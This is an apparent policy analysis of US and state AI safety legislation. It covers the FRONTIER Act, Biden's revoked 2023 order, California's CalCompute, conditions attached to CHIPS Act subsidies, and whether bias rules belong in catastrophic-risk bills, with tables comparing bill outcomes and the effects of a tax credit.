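Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her November outline would let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the outline would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. These changes would make the bill stricter without adding other subjects.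 Obernolte had not agreed to them by the start of December, so even a narrow bill can lose its coalition.

### President Biden's 2023 order

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was very broad, even though it did not need votes in Congress. Developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the government about their safety tests and how they protected the models from theft. Biden also told agencies to deal with discrimination in housing, public benefits and criminal justice, and the order covered workers, privacy, competition and immigration. One of its eight guiding principles was equity and civil rights.

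The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, claiming that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended developers' duty to report safety tests, along with the order's other provisions.

The equity provisions made the order easier to attack, but it might have been revoked without them. Critics also objected that Biden had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a law meant for national defence, and a new president can revoke a narrow order as easily as a broad one.

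Parts of Biden's programme that had their own institutions lasted longer. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute under a new name, and Obernolte's bills would put both the institute and the research computing programme into law. This suggests that a safety programme with its own office and budget is more likely to survive a change of government, though two examples are weak evidence.

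### CalCompute

Scott Wiener put plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, into both SB 1047 and SB 53. They helped answer the complaint that safety rules favour companies that can already afford huge amounts of computing power. They also gave groups concerned with economic inequality a reason to join the coalition. One of these groups, Economic Security California Action, co-sponsored both bills.

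CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, imposed no duty on developers, so it gave them little to oppose. SB 53 sets up a group to design the cluster, but even that section takes effect only if legislators fund it. Including CalCompute was not decisive, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained it, and signed SB 53, which did too.

University researchers could use a public computing cluster to study how models fail, but a start-up could use it to train a more capable model, so funding the cluster is not in itself safety spending. California could make it a safety subsidy by reserving, say, a quarter of the machine time for safety research.

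### Conditions on chip subsidies

Extra conditions can weaken a subsidy even after it becomes law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support semiconductor factories in the United States. Companies that received grants had to pay construction workers the prevailing local wage and accept limits on expanding in China. The Commerce Department told companies seeking more than $150 million to plan child care for their workers and to share part of any unexpectedly high profits with the government. It also favoured companies that promised to limit share buybacks.

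Critics, including the columnist Ezra Klein, argued that too many worthy goals would make the factories slower and more expensive to build. The department announced its first preliminary award in December 2023, 16 months after the act passed. In October 2024 a new law exempted some subsidised factories from federal environmental review, which suggests Congress thought the review requirement, at least, was causing delay.

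The main chipmakers, Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron, all accepted grants despite the child care and profit-sharing conditions. Child care may have helped them hire, and profit sharing could let the government recover money from projects that needed less help than expected. The same act also offered a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories without these conditions, but most large projects used both, so nobody can separate the effect of the conditions from the effects of construction costs, labour shortages and long negotiations.

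Suppose a 25 percent tax credit on all safety spending comes with unrelated conditions that cost each claimant $10 million a year. A developer would gain from claiming the credit only if it spent more than $40 million a year on safety.

| Qualifying safety spending | Credit | Net gain after conditions | Gain as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $5m | Loss of $5m | None, so the developer does not claim |
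| $60m | $15m | $5m | 8.3% |
| $200m | $50m | $40m | 20% |

A fixed cost mainly discourages small claimants. A developer that already claims the credit still gets 25 cents for each extra dollar it spends on safety. But if the conditions cost 10 cents per dollar of safety spending, every claimant's incentive falls to 15 cents.

A condition can still be worth including if it serves the purpose of the subsidy. For example, requiring a developer to publish its safety research lets other companies benefit from it. A child care plan might help the developer's staff, but it would do nothing for AI safety.

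### Whether bias belongs in a safety law

People who want bias rules in safety laws point out that discrimination is happening now, and that a law that omits it leaves victims unprotected. Senator Mark Kelly's 2025 plan combined job programmes, energy and safety testing, but mentioned bias only briefly. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that discriminatory harms are part of public trust. He wanted the plan to say much more about banking, education, employment and housing.

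Legislators who promise to deal with bias later may never do so. Venzke pointed to Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 bill that would have required companies to test algorithms for discrimination before using them and every year after. Congress did not pass it. Colorado passed a bias law but replaced it before enforcing it. Once a catastrophic-risk law is in force, its supporters also have less reason to help civil rights groups pass a law on bias.

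A combined law could also save money, because whistleblower protections, incident reports and outside evaluators can serve both purposes. Civil rights groups also bring members and political influence, so a safety bill that ignores their concerns may lose Democratic votes while its sponsors seek Republican ones.

People who prefer a narrow law worry that there is little money for catastrophic risk. If the federal testing centre gets $20 million a year and each specialist costs $400,000 including equipment, it can employ 50. Assigning half to bias would leave 25 to test for loss of control and for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Companies would face a similar choice. As with the eight areas in the proposed tax credit, a developer could spend its money on bias tests because they cost less or help sell its products.

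Combining AI safety with other subjects in one bill has also become politically difficult. In November 2025, Trump called on Congress to block state AI laws and complained of "DEI ideology" in AI models. A Republican who would vote for safeguards against biological weapons may well reject the same safeguards in a bill that also covers discrimination.

Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's narrow RAISE Act, said that it only put into law the safety promises developers had already made. His co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, compared the act to requiring brakes on cars. Both were arguing for a short list of basic duties and did not claim that bias is unimportant. TechRepublic's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2025) describes the act as leaving bias and effects on workers for future legislation. Bores had introduced a separate bill against algorithmic discrimination in January 2025, but the legislature did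 not pass it with the RAISE Act.

The best argument for separate laws is that bias and catastrophic risk involve different companies. Frontier laws generally put their main duties on a few large developers, while much hiring and lending software comes from smaller firms. Bias rules added to a frontier law would not cover those firms. Lowering the revenue threshold to reach them would also require them to write plans for catastrophes that their products can't cause.

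This argument holds only if the narrow law leaves other protections alone. Trahan's draft expressly preserved state civil rights and anti-discrimination laws and state rules on how businesses use AI. A federal safety law that displaced state bias laws without replacing them would make some people worse off. Civil rights groups have good reason to distrust a promise to legislate later unless the sponsors have already introduced the second bill and are working to pass it.

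### Whether wider bills fail more often

Seven AI laws and bills that have reached a final result allow a rough test of the claim that widening sinks bills.

| Bill | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk, plus CalCompute | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, plus CalCompute | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Signed, with changes |
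| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Signed |
| EU AI Act | Product safety, rights and systemic risk | Passed |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Several AI subjects, including notice of layoffs | Signed |
| Utah HB 286 | Catastrophic risk and child protection | Died in the state Senate |

These seven bills can't show whether widening makes a bill more likely to fail, because the result depends on how the two California bills are classified. If they count as narrow, three of the four narrow bills became law (75 percent), compared with two of the three wide ones (67 percent). But CalCompute was arguably a second subject. If the California bills count as wide, both remaining narrow bills became law, compared with three of the five wide ones (60 percent), and the gap grows from 8 percentage points to 40.

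How much SB 1047 and SB 53 demanded of developers seems to explain their outcomes better than how many subjects they covered. SB 1047 was narrow, but its audits and the risk of large lawsuits gave developers strong reasons to fight it. SB 53 kept CalCompute and dropped most of what developers disliked.

The Utah bill required large developers to publish safety plans and, for widely used chatbots, child protection plans. Broadband Breakfast reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The child protection rules were probably not the main problem, because Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had said the administration would not target state laws on children's online safety, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

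The same article offers some support for narrow bills. When a House subcommittee considered children's online safety in December 2025, many of the narrower bills had bipartisan support, while broader ones split the parties over preemption of state laws and the strength of enforcement. But a narrow bill can raise those disputes too.

### Drafting remedies

A closed list of qualifying work limits what companies can count as safety spending. For example, a credit could cover only tests for dangerous abilities, research on controlling models, and protection of model weights from theft. Legislators would find it harder to add other subjects unnoticed, and companies would find it harder to relabel other work as safety. But closed lists become outdated quickly because the field changes fast. SB 53's narrow list of reportable incidents did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A law could let a regulator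 add new kinds of work each year, provided that the work reduces catastrophic risk and the regulator explains why.

Separate bills let legislators vote on each subject alone. Separate chapters, as in the EU's Act and code, keep the subjects in one law but give each its own duties and budget. Chapters work better when no subject has enough votes to pass alone, but separate bills are better when opposition to one subject is likely to defeat the others. Either approach works better if the law also sets aside money for work on catastrophic risk and bars officials from spending it on other work.

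Legislators could also tie two bills together, so that neither takes effect unless both pass. This would reassure civil rights groups that safety advocates will not abandon them, but it is risky. If each bill has an independent 60 percent chance of passing, the chance that both pass is only 36 percent. The tie makes sense only if it brings in enough new support to make up for the lower odds.

California's constitution limits each bill to one subject, but its courts accept provisions that are reasonably related to each other, so SB 53 could combine safety disclosures, whistleblower protection and public computing. Congress has no general single-subject rule. The House requires amendments to be relevant to the bill but can waive this requirement, and the Senate usually lets members propose unrelated amendments. Stricter single-subject rules could prevent useful compromises.

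A sunset, or expiry date, forces legislators to review a provision that they might otherwise leave in place for decades. In the June draft, preemption would have expired after three years, which Trahan called a "forcing function". The federal testing centre's powers would have expired then too, just as its staff gained experience. An expiry date suits a concession such as preemption better than it suits a safety office that needs to recruit specialists.

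A bill can also take in another subject because an expiring provision needs new legislation to extend it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but disputes over a federal cybersecurity agency had delayed its long-term renewal. Obernolte and Trahan included an extension to 2035 in the Great American AI Act.
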